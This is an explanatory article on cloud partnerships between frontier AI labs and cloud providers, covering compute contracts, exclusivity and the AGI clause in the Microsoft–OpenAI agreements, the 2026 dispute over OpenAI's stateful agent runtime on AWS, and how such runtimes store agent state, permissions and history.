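# Cloud partnerships for frontier AI models: stateful agents, custom models and the independence of AI labs

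## What a cloud partnership with an AI lab consists of

A cloud partnership is a set of commercial agreements between a company that trains AI models and a company that owns large data centres. The cloud company rents out computing power, usually sells the AI company's models to its own business customers, and often buys a stake in the AI company. The best-known partnerships are between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft and Amazon, and between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Since 27 February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon announced a joint service for AI agents, these agreements have also covered the software in which models work inside customers' systems. This makes it important who can watch or stop a model running on another company's machines, and whether an AI company with large obligations to its suppliers can still hold back a model it considers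 unsafe.

### Why the labs rent their computers

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google. A frontier model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a very large body of text and other data, until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

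Running a trained model also takes computing power. For every question a user sends, the chips have to work through the model's weights to produce an answer, a step engineers call inference. A lab therefore pays for training before it has anything to sell, and then for inference as long as people use the product.

The amounts have grown quickly. OpenAI, which reports its capacity in electrical power, had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It put Anthropic at about 1.2 million. OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between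 research and serving users, while Anthropic's spending favours research much more heavily. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers.

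Few companies can build at this scale. The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers, a loose term that usually covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Those five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected about $770 billion for the year. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud matter most for partnerships with labs. Google DeepMind can use its parent's machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use.

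Frontier labs get only some of the hyperscalers' chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier labs, though their share is growing. The labs also rent from other companies. OpenAI rents from Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from SpaceX. But the big three clouds also bring the labs customers, because many businesses already keep their data and software there.

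Those customers normally reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and get a reply. The customer gets answers but never receives the model's weights. A stateless API keeps no context between requests, so the caller must resend all the needed context each time. This is clumsy for an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent handling a refund might look up an order, check the company's policy, issue the payment and write to the customer. A stateful runtime is a service that stores the agent's memory, progress, files and permissions between steps and sessions.

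### Five roles for one cloud company

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, describes the terms of the agreements: shares in the lab and in its revenue, exclusive rights, board seats or rights of consultation, promises by the lab to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, and exchanges of engineers, training data and technical information. Not every deal included every term. The terms are easier to understand if one separates the five roles a cloud company can have in relation to a lab: supplier of computing power, seller of the lab's models, investor, customer and competitor.

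The cloud provider's oldest and simplest role is to supply computing capacity. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS to use "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (Fortune, 2025). Amazon planned to have all the capacity in place by the end of 2026.

The cloud company sells the lab's models to its own customers. AWS does this through Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

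Supply and sale can involve the same kind of chip in the same building, but the lab's control over the chips can differ. A lab that rents capacity for its own use can move it from serving customers to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the lab may not have this control over the machines on which a cloud company runs the lab's models for the cloud's customers. The financial terms of these sales also vary by lab. Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own, pays for the computing power, and also gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing power.

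A preliminary filing for Anthropic's share offering projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company afterwards and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their Class N shares generally carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". Together, the two cloud companies would hold more than a quarter of the economic interest but almost none of the ordinary voting power. These shareholdings don't show how much influence the two companies have through their other contracts with Anthropic.

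Microsoft is a customer of Anthropic. It builds Claude into its Copilot assistants for programmers and office workers, and in November 2025 it committed to keep doing so.

A cloud partner can also be a lab's competitor, which requires no contract. Google DeepMind trains Gemini, a direct rival to Claude, while Google rents computers to Anthropic and owns part of it. Microsoft has been trying to rely less on OpenAI, and in April 2026 it released its own models for generating images and transcribing speech, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Through its other four roles, a cloud partner may learn how a lab develops its models, how much customers use them and what the lab earns. The FTC staff warned that a partner could use such knowledge to build competing products. They presented this as a possibility to watch, and did not report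 that any company had done it or assess whether anyone had broken the law.

### The main deals, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began with a single cloud partner, while Anthropic had two within its first year of large deals.

- July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, at a time when, as OpenAI (2019) put it, its work required "a lot of capital for computational power".
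- January 2023: Microsoft (2023) announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, following those of 2019 and 2021, and Azure was to run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.
- Early 2023: Google invested $300 million in Anthropic for a reported 10% stake and became its "preferred cloud provider", as Fortune (2023) recounted later that year.
- September 2023: Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake, and AWS became the lab's primary cloud provider, as set out in Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*.
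- 3 November 2025: OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS, some months after Microsoft had ceased to be its exclusive cloud provider.
- 18 November 2025: Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, while Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion in it, according to Anthropic (2025).
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon.

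By the end of this sequence, the clouds and labs were no longer paired off. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon was about to do the same. The November 2025 deal made Claude the only frontier model on sale at all three major clouds. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) described developers and cloud providers as tying their models, chips and computing resources together "despite being competitors". Amazon continued to invest in Anthropic after its new alliance with OpenAI. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and committed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google committed up to $40 billion.

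### The package of February 2026

The agreement between OpenAI and Amazon is the clearest example of a partnership that combines all five roles. It is also much larger than earlier partnerships. As of January 2025, publicly reported investments in the three partnerships the FTC studied totaled about $24 billion, and Amazon has promised roughly twice that to OpenAI alone. OpenAI (2026) and Amazon published nearly identical texts, each with five parts.

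| Part | What the companies announced | Amazon's role |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful runtime | A jointly developed service on Bedrock in which agents built on OpenAI's models keep context, remember earlier work and use tools and data | Seller and co-developer |
| Distribution of Frontier | AWS becomes the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents | Seller |
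| Trainium capacity | OpenAI will use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips, and the $38 billion contract grows by $100 billion over eight years | Supplier |
| Custom models | OpenAI's models, adapted for Amazon, which Amazon's teams can tailor further for its customer-facing products | Customer |
| Investment | $50 billion, of which $15 billion comes first and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met" | Investor |

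"Third-party" means that the exclusive right applies only to outside clouds, so OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself. The 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity slightly exceed all the capacity OpenAI was using, from all its suppliers, at the end of 2025. No term in the package covers the fifth role, competitor, but the part about custom models reflects it. OpenAI wrote that these would "complement" the models already available to Amazon's developers, including Nova, Amazon's own model family.

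The arrangement is better understood as a bundle of contracts than as the single strategic partnership the two companies presented, because its parts have different histories and timetables. The computing supply extends a purchase OpenAI made in November 2025. The runtime was still a plan, and the companies expected to launch it within a few months. The sale of OpenAI's ordinary API on Bedrock had to wait for a change to Microsoft's contract, because until 27 April 2026 only Microsoft's cloud could offer it. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that its models and its coding agent, Codex, were on sale through Bedrock, while Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI, a service for agents that keep context across longer tasks, was still in public preview. Engineers from both companies are still working on the underlying software. *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic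 Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Matt Wood, the head of AI at AWS, describing an "ongoing engineering project" to build a new harness, the software around a model that manages its context, calls its tools and determines the next step.

Contracts in such a bundle can conflict. OpenAI has promised to use a large amount of Trainium capacity, and a company with a bill that size would normally want to sell its products through as many outlets as possible, but the Frontier agreement rules out two of the largest, Azure and Google Cloud. Both terms suit Amazon, because customers who buy Frontier through AWS add to the demand for Amazon's chips. The combination works for OpenAI only if AWS and OpenAI's own sales staff together bring in enough business.

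Amazon has mixed interests. As an investor, it gains when OpenAI earns more from each customer, but as a customer it would like to pay OpenAI less. When an Amazon product team chooses Nova over a custom OpenAI model, it helps Amazon's own model business but reduces the revenue of a company in which Amazon is investing up to $50 billion. Amazon also sells Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's on Bedrock. OpenAI stated in December that its models had grown faster there than any other provider's, in less than six months. Some of that growth may have come at Claude's expense. Amazon is better protected against that outcome than either lab because it sells both labs' models and invests in both companies.

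A delay on safety grounds would affect nearly every part of the partnership. Suppose OpenAI held back a new model for three months of further testing. Amazon would still expect OpenAI to use the computing capacity it had promised to use, but would have less to sell. Amazon's product teams would have to wait for any custom version of the model, while its Nova team would gain three months on a rival. The effect on Amazon's investment is harder to judge, because the February announcement did not name the conditions for the remaining $35 billion. If a delay put that money at risk, OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to release the model sooner.

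## Exclusive rights, and why contracts separated stateless from stateful access

When Amazon obtained its exclusive right to distribute Frontier, Microsoft already held exclusive rights over much of OpenAI's technology. The two companies' rights could coexist only if they covered different things. A cloud company can hold four separate rights over a lab's products, though news reports tend to call them all "exclusivity".

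### Hosting, distribution, first launch and licence

Exclusive hosting means that a product may run only on one company's machines. Exclusive distribution means that only one outside company may sell it. Different companies can hold these two rights. For example, a business might buy an OpenAI product from Amazon while it runs in Microsoft's data centres. A right of first launch lets one cloud offer a product before the others, which may offer it later.

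A licence to intellectual property (IP) lets the cloud company use the lab's technology in its own products. If the licence is exclusive, the lab can't license the technology to anyone else, though it may still be allowed to sell it directly. In September 2020 news broke that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the terms soon afterwards in a message to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", Altman wrote, adding that OpenAI would keep offering the model to everyone through its API. TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces part of the message, which became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

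Having a copy of the weights matters if a lab later wants to withdraw a model. A distributor can no longer sell the model once the lab stops supplying it, but a licensee that holds the weights can keep running it, and the lab has to rely on the licence terms to stop the licensee.

Microsoft and OpenAI have divided these rights differently at different times.

| Date | Hosting | Distribution by outside clouds | First launch | Licence to OpenAI's IP |
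|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Azure only | Microsoft, as preferred commercial partner | No announced right | Commercial licence from 2019; exclusive for GPT-3 from 2020 |
| January 2025 | API on Azure only; Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft only, for the API | No announced right | Use in Microsoft's products, through 2030 |
| October 2025 | API products on Azure; other products made with third parties on any cloud; first refusal ends | Microsoft only, for the API, with an exception for US national security customers | No announced right | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032 |
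| February 2026 | Stateless API and OpenAI's own products on Azure | Microsoft for the stateless API, AWS for Frontier | No announced right | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Any cloud | Any cloud, though OpenAI has promised Frontier to AWS | Azure, with an exception | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

### From one cloud to several

OpenAI was an Amazon customer before it became a Microsoft partner. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found a 2016 Microsoft slide deck describing OpenAI's research on AWS. Amazon was selling the lab $50 million worth of computing for $10 million. OpenAI switched to Azure that autumn.

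Microsoft's 2019 investment came with exclusive cloud rights, a commercial licence and an option to invest a second billion dollars. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, the revenue from Azure would far exceed the capped return on the investment. Exclusive hosting was valuable because every new user of OpenAI's products would add to Azure's business, even when OpenAI made the sale.

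OpenAI's need for computing power strained that arrangement. In January 2025, as OpenAI joined other companies in Stargate, a programme of new data centres, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity (Microsoft, 2025). It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to another supplier. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The API stayed on Azure, so OpenAI could train a model in another company's data centre but had to serve it to developers from Microsoft's.

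By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the change. According to GeekWire, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the change under a right that dated from 2019. Microsoft approved it and came out of the negotiation with a 27% stake, longer rights to OpenAI's models and a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and six days later OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS.

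The October agreement also let OpenAI develop products jointly with other companies. OpenAI (2025) announced that API products made with a third party would be exclusive to Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. The announcement did not define an API product. The term clearly covers plain access to a model and excludes a consumer chatbot. An agent service falls somewhere in between, because developers reach it through an API but get a completed task back.

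### The AGI clause

Several of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract, which became public during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Under the terms that applied until October 2025, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had built AGI.

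The clause let OpenAI's nonprofit board keep the company's most powerful systems from Microsoft. It also helped OpenAI in negotiations, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

A financial test reportedly made that harder. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information on an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI therefore could not have cut Microsoft off until its technology could generate enough profit to cover Microsoft's full return.

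In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder objected that the companies had published no clear definition, criteria or list of panel members. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the announced process could not begin until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI never did, Microsoft's exclusive rights would last through 2030, as Microsoft told investors in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

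A verified declaration of AGI would also have mattered less than before. Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity over OpenAI's IP and API, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would have kept its rights to the models and products. Those rights now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not describe. The clause therefore no longer kept advanced models from Microsoft, and six months later the companies gave up most of what remained of it.

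If OpenAI kept a finished model inside the company on safety grounds, Microsoft might still have had a right to it through its rights to research methods. OpenAI put models intended only for internal use or research in this category, and Microsoft's rights to the category lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Lockwood, in notes on the agreement, found the distinction between research IP and other IP unclear.

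The agreement of April 2026 made OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this wording that the AGI clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are right about the revenue payments, and Microsoft's exclusivity ended on the day of the agreement without any declaration of AGI. But the announcement did not mention research methods, so the panel may still have a role there. *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* (Sources) argues that access to computing power from other clouds was worth more to OpenAI than the clause.

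### The statement of 27 February 2026

On the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon, it also published a joint statement with Microsoft. The two companies wrote that their agreements had "always contemplated" such collaborations and that the terms of October 2025 had not changed. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft then set out what stayed on Azure:

- Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of stateless APIs for OpenAI's models, which customers could buy from Microsoft or from OpenAI.
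- Azure would host any stateless API calls that resulted from OpenAI's work with another company, including Amazon.
- Azure would continue to host OpenAI's own products, including Frontier.

Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other clouds.

The October announcement distinguished only between API and non-API products and did not use the word "stateless". Adding the word in February made a large difference to Amazon, because Microsoft could have argued under the October wording that the runtime on Bedrock was an API product OpenAI had made with a third party, and therefore belonged on Azure. The February wording gave Microsoft an exclusive right to APIs that keep nothing between requests, which left room on AWS for a service that stores an agent's memory and permissions.

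Frontier shows how two companies can divide hosting and distribution. AWS could be the only outside cloud to sell it while Azure ran it. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement with Amazon that the Trainium capacity it was taking from AWS would support demand for Frontier as well as for the runtime, which is difficult to reconcile with Azure running Frontier. The two statements could both be true if Frontier's management software runs on Azure while the agents it manages run on AWS, but neither announcement described such an arrangement.

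### An agent that makes 40 calls

The February wording is easy to apply to a program that sends one question and gets one answer, but much harder to apply to an agent. Suppose a retailer uses an agent on AWS to investigate a disputed delivery. The agent's files, memory and permissions stay on AWS, but its harness calls an OpenAI model 40 times to finish the job. Each call sends the model the instructions, the relevant records and the results so far, and the model returns the next step.

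The harness resends the history with each call, as developers have to do with a stateless API, where every request is, in VentureBeat's words, "an isolated event". The service as a whole is stateful, even though each of the 40 calls looks stateless on its own.

Microsoft's best argument starts from the wording of the joint statement, whose promise about third parties covered "any stateless API calls to OpenAI models that result from a collaboration". The October terms had referred to products, but this promise referred to calls, and each of the 40 calls fits the description. Microsoft could add that its right would otherwise be easy to get around. A customer could open a session on AWS, ask one question and close it. The runtime would have saved a record of the session, but the customer would have received what only Azure was supposed to provide. On Microsoft's reading, AWS may store the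 agent's state and run its tools, but the model itself has to run on Azure. Each of the 40 steps would then send the retailer's data from one cloud to the other and back.

Amazon and OpenAI could answer that the statement was about something customers buy. It described stateless APIs as available for purchase from Microsoft or OpenAI, and the retailer can't buy the 40 calls separately, since they are internal steps in a different product. Almost any agent service built on a language model works through repeated calls, so if each call counted, OpenAI could hardly offer such a service on another cloud without sending all the model's work to Azure. On this reading, the promise about third parties could still apply to, for example, an Amazon product team that sends single requests to a custom OpenAI model.

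The computing contract also supports Amazon's side. Part of the Trainium capacity is meant for the runtime, and storing files and permissions does not require AI chips on that scale. OpenAI and Amazon evidently expected the runtime's model calls to run in Amazon's data centres. But Microsoft did not sign that contract, so that expectation would not settle what OpenAI had promised Microsoft.

Amazon's reading fits the whole set of deals better, while Microsoft's is closer to the literal words of the sentence about calls. Microsoft's complaint about evasion would be strong if customers could use the runtime to get ordinary single answers, but much weaker if it accepted only tasks that relied on stored state. The chips might also keep some of the model's intermediate results between calls. Later calls would then depend on earlier ones and be harder to describe as isolated requests.

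### The dispute and the agreement of April 2026

The Financial Times reported on 18 March 2026 that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon (Profit, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). Techzine reported that Microsoft argued all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure. TechSpot quoted an unnamed person at Microsoft as telling the newspaper, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it". According to a Particle News summary, a person familiar with OpenAI's position denied that the runtime gave customers "backdoor access" to stateless models. Their dispute was over the problem that the 40 calls illustrate.

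Microsoft's claim was broader than the February statement, which reserved only stateless access for Azure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* reported Microsoft's view that the arrangement might violate the "spirit, if not the letter" of its deal. This cautious position suggests that Microsoft, though threatening to sue, was not certain it would win on the contract's wording. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were also already examining its cloud licensing, which a source told the Financial Times might discourage it from suing.

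OpenAI also wanted a change. Denise Dresser, its head of revenue, wrote in a leaked memo that the partnership with Microsoft had been "foundational to our success" but "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She also described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*, which quoted the memo.

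Microsoft never sued, and no court or arbitrator had decided what "stateless" meant in the contract when the companies amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products to customers on any cloud, so the question about the 40 calls no longer mattered between the two companies.

Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. As SiliconANGLE pointed out, this means OpenAI could also license its technology to Amazon or another company. OpenAI and Amazon had not announced such a licence in February. The freedom to use other clouds does not by itself give Amazon any rights in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI can run them on machines it rents from AWS without granting such rights.

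Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, which CNBC has put at 20%, but only up to a total cap that neither company disclosed. Both gained some certainty, because OpenAI knew the most it would owe and Microsoft no longer risked losing the payments if AGI was declared.

Investors saw the deal as a loss for Microsoft, whose shares fell about 3% that day, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Microsoft has nevertheless kept earning a great deal from OpenAI without exclusivity. It earned $24.1 billion in the year to 30 June, an average of about $6 billion a quarter, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026), which took the figure from Microsoft's annual filing. At the end of October, Microsoft reported about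 $10 billion for a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The annual figure includes revenue-sharing payments as well as other commercial deals, so it doesn't show how much exclusivity was worth.

Microsoft also obtained a right of first launch. Under the announced terms, OpenAI's products reach Azure before other clouds, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. Read literally, the exception requires both inability and unwillingness, so Microsoft could delay a product that it was able to support but did not want to. The companies probably did not intend this, and both Windows Central and The Next Web restated the condition with "or". The announcement set no minimum length for Azure's head start. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said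 the same day that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock within weeks.

A right of first launch determines which cloud gets a model first, but doesn't oblige OpenAI to release the model by any date. It is therefore less of a burden than a deadline for a lab that wants to delay a model.

### What AWS's right to Frontier covers now

The April agreement removed Microsoft's restrictions on OpenAI but could not cancel OpenAI's promise to Amazon. OpenAI's announcement that it could serve all its products on any cloud meant that Microsoft would no longer object. Unless Amazon also agreed to a change, AWS remained the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier. The Next Web described the new terms as giving OpenAI the freedom to honour its commitment to Amazon.

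AWS's exclusive right may conflict with Microsoft's right of first launch. If "ship first on Azure" means Microsoft may sell each new product to its own customers, AWS can't be Frontier's exclusive outside distributor. The two promises are compatible if Azure only has to run Frontier first, while OpenAI and AWS sell it. They are also compatible if new versions of Frontier are exempt from the Azure rule, but the April announcement did not mention an exemption.

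AWS's right covers one named product, Frontier, and the April agreement made substitutes easier to offer. Google Cloud can now sell access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI agrees, and a customer could build its own system for managing agents on top of them. Microsoft is in a stronger position than Google because its licence covers OpenAI's products as well as its models. It may be able to use that technology in a competing agent platform without selling anything called Frontier.

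Frontier could still be valuable to Amazon if customers come to depend on the software that manages their agents. CIO Dive reported that Alastair Woolcock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects dependence to shift from cloud infrastructure to the control of workflows, data governance and the coordination of agents. A company that had set up hundreds of agents in Frontier, with their permissions and shared records, would find it harder to leave than one that only sent requests to a model. Customers who wanted to buy Frontier through a cloud provider would have to use AWS.

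## How a stateful agent service works

A language model doesn't retain information between calls, so a stateful service has to store it outside the model. Customers choosing such a service are largely choosing which company will run that storage.

### The loop, the sandbox and the runtime

An agent's harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and the details to pass to it, such as an order number. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model returns a final answer.

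The loop is a small program. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available* argues that the hard part is everything around it, including isolated computers, storage, passwords, monitoring and a place for memory. In AWS's *AgentCore harness in now generally available* (2026), the harness does several of these jobs. It manages the context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), saves state, recovers from failures and keeps sessions apart.

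Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) distinguishes the harness, which calls the model, from the sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent's code runs so that a mistake does less damage. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual computer with files and a command line, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026). The runtime is the complete service, made up of the harness, the sandboxes and the stores, and some company has to keep it running.

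### Five kinds of state

In February 2026 OpenAI promised that agents on the new runtime would carry a "working context" from step to step. *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the contents of this context as memory and history, the state of tools and workflows, the agent's environment, and the limits of its identity and permissions. Memory and history last for different lengths of time, so they are best treated separately, which makes five kinds of state.

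The conversation history records one session's instructions, messages, tool requests and results. It grows with every step, and the company that runs the harness usually stores it. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of sessions it hosts until the customer deletes them, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

Long-term memory holds facts that should outlast a session, such as a customer's preference for store credit over cash. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers this memory as a public beta and keeps it in stores separate from the sessions. According to i-SCOOP, a company can set up one store for each user or team and attach a read-only store of company rules to many sessions.

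Workflow progress is the record of which steps the agent has finished and which are waiting. A harness could work this out from the history, but harnesses summarise long histories, and a summary might omit a completed payment. Long tasks therefore need a separate record, normally in a database that the runtime's operator maintains.

Files and running processes are part of the sandbox, so their location depends on who supplies it. Until March 2026, an agent on AgentCore lost its files when a session stopped. AWS then introduced a preview of a directory whose contents survive after the sandbox shuts down (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage*, 2026). But a running program is held in the sandbox's working memory, so it ends when the sandbox shuts down and the agent has to restart it.

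Identity and permissions determine what the agent may do in other systems. On AWS, they are managed in Identity and Access Management (IAM), which also controls what a company's employees and programs may do there. Passwords and access keys need separate protection because the agent writes and runs code that can read whatever is in the sandbox. Anthropic's design keeps these secrets in its vaults outside the sandbox. E2B, a company that runs sandboxes for OpenAI's customers, uses two keys. The customer's application uses one to create sessions and never puts it in the sandbox. The other goes into the sandbox but permits little more than listing the available models.

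A service that stores all this can't offer zero data retention, which many business customers want. Under that arrangement, a provider keeps none of a customer's prompts or answers once it has replied. Anthropic excludes its hosted agents from it, even when the customer supplies the sandbox, because their sessions are stateful. OpenAI has the same restriction on its own service. A customer that wants a stateful agent but doesn't want the provider to retain its data has to run the session store itself.

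### A refund that takes three days

Suppose a customer asks a bicycle shop on Monday for a $900 refund on a damaged bicycle. The shop requires a manager to approve any refund above $500, and the manager is away until Thursday. On a stateful service the task could run like this:

1. The shop's application opens a session on Monday morning. The runtime starts a sandbox and gives the agent an identity that may read orders and request refunds.
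2. The harness sends the complaint, the instructions and the list of tools to the model. The model replies with a request to look up the order.
3. The harness checks that the agent may use the order database, runs the lookup and adds the result to the history. After several more rounds, the history contains the refund policy and a description of the damage, and the model requests a $900 refund.
4. The payment tool blocks the refund because it finds no approval. The runtime saves a checkpoint with the history, the files and a record that the refund is proposed but neither approved nor paid.
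5. The runtime notifies the shop's application that the session needs a decision, and then shuts down the sandbox. Until Thursday the task exists only as stored data, and no model or program is running.
6. The manager approves, and the application sends the decision to the same session. The runtime starts a new sandbox with the saved files, and the harness rebuilds the context from the stored history. The model requests the refund again, and this time the payment tool finds the approval and pays.
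7. Every action has left an entry in a log with the time, the agent's identity and the tool it used. The shop's own system holds the manager's approval, so a complete audit record has to link the two.

Commercial services already supply most of these pieces. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes automatic messages that notify the customer's application when an agent has finished or needs input, and sessions that resume where they left off. AWS gives each OpenAI-powered agent on Bedrock its own identity and logs each of its actions, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026).

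The $500 limit holds because the shop put it in the payment tool. If it were only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model might overlook it. Anthropic likewise argues that when agents run without a person checking each step, "the limits have to be built into the system itself".

A task that pauses for three days also needs safeguards that a three-second task doesn't. The checkpoint preserves what the agent read on Monday, but by Thursday the card company may have returned the customer's money, so a careful harness would look up the order again before paying. It would also check the agent's current permissions. If, on Wednesday, the shop had withdrawn the agent's right to request refunds, a runtime that restored Monday's access keys along with the files would reverse that decision. Each refund also needs a unique reference number. If the payment goes through but the confirmation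 gets lost, the harness may try again, and the number lets the payment system recognise the second request as a duplicate.

AWS and OpenAI have much longer tasks in mind. Wood told Haranas that he expected agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years". At the current pace of model releases, an agent that ran for a year would probably outlast its original model, and the new model would have to continue from a history the old one wrote.

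### What it costs to resend the history

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that each of an agent's 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the history. With a stateless API, the caller sends 2,000 tokens in the first call, 4,000 in the second and 80,000 in the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 40 × 41 / 2 = 1,640,000 tokens.

If the caller only had to send each piece once, the total would be 80,000 tokens. The stateless caller sends 20.5 times as much, and the ratio rises with the length of the task. At 80 steps it sends 6.48 million tokens, almost four times as many for twice the steps.

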